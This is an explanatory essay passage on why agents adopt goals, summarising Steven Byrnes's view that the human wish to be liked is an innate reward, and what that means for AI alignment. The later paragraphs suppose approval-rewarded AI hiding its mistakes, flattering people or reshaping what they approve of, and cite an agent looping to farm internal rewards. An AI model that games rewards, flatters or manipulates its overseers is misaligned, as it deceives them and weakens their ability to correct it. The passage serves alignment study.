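Adopting a goal is harder to explain without a social reward. If an agent's reward depends only on the task, watching somebody pursue a different goal gives it no reason to want that goal too. It may pursue the goal by mistake, as the GoalCycle3D agent did with the anti-expert, but further training should correct this. But an agent that values approval can come to do almost anything others approve of. Imitation learning can also transfer what looks like a goal, because an agent that copies everything a person does will appear to want what that person wants.

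### Byrnes on the wish to be liked

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what human brains might imply for AI, thinks much of human social behaviour comes from innate rewards. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, he focuses on the desire to be liked or admired, particularly by people we admire.

Byrnes gives several reasons to think this desire is innate. It would have been useful in evolution, because people help and defer to those they like. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else. Adults do too. Byrnes would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks was a secret admirer than that an obscure official was, even if the official could be of more help. The desire seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot between people, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. Byrnes thinks this pattern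 is more typical of innate drives, such as sensitivity to pain, than of useful habits that everybody learns. There is also evidence from rodents that small groups of cells deep in the brain control some social behaviour.

None of these reasons is conclusive. Every baby depends on adults who feed and comfort it, so babies in every culture could learn early that being liked leads to good things. The feeling could then extend to film stars. Learned habits also vary between people, especially if their childhoods differ. The rodent evidence shows that brains can have innate social drives, but not that this is one of them.

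Byrnes also points out that any such drive has to respond to thoughts that depend on learning. Suppose an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. To feel hurt, you need to understand language, politics and this particular person, all of which you learned after birth. Genes can't specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will represent the insult, so an innate circuit needs another way to recognise it. Byrnes tentatively suggests that thinking about another person's feeling briefly and faintly produces the same feeling in oneself, and that the innate circuit can detect this faint feeling and respond to it without understanding the remark.

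The argument matters for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Byrnes proposes that people receive something like a reward when others approve of them, or when they imagine that approval. This would explain why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. An AI trained by reinforcement learning would have no such reward unless its programmers put one in, and nobody yet knows how to write it. Byrnes therefore expects powerful agents of this kind to pursue their goals ruthlessly by default. Language models differ because they pick up some approval-seeking behaviour from human writing, but Byrnes is unsure whether it would last in much more capable systems.

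One objection is that an agent rewarded for approval might get it by hiding its mistakes, flattering people or, if it were powerful enough, changing what they approve of. Byrnes takes this seriously and doesn't recommend simply copying human drives into machines. One possible answer is that people also care about the approval of those they can't manipulate, such as a fictional hero, and that their resulting pride in being honest might last even when they could lie safely. We don't know whether an artificial agent would develop this kind of pride. The agent that went round in loops to collect internal rewards is a small example of how an internal stand-in for somebody's approval can fail.

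It is also unclear whose approval should count. A person may care a lot about what friends think but very little about what strangers think, and an AI could end up caring just as little about what any human thinks.

Byrnes's argument is mainly about values, and it gives little support to the idea that agents need a drive to learn skills. If the psychopaths it mentions really do lack the desire to be liked, they still learn to speak, read and do a job, and they learn most of this from others.
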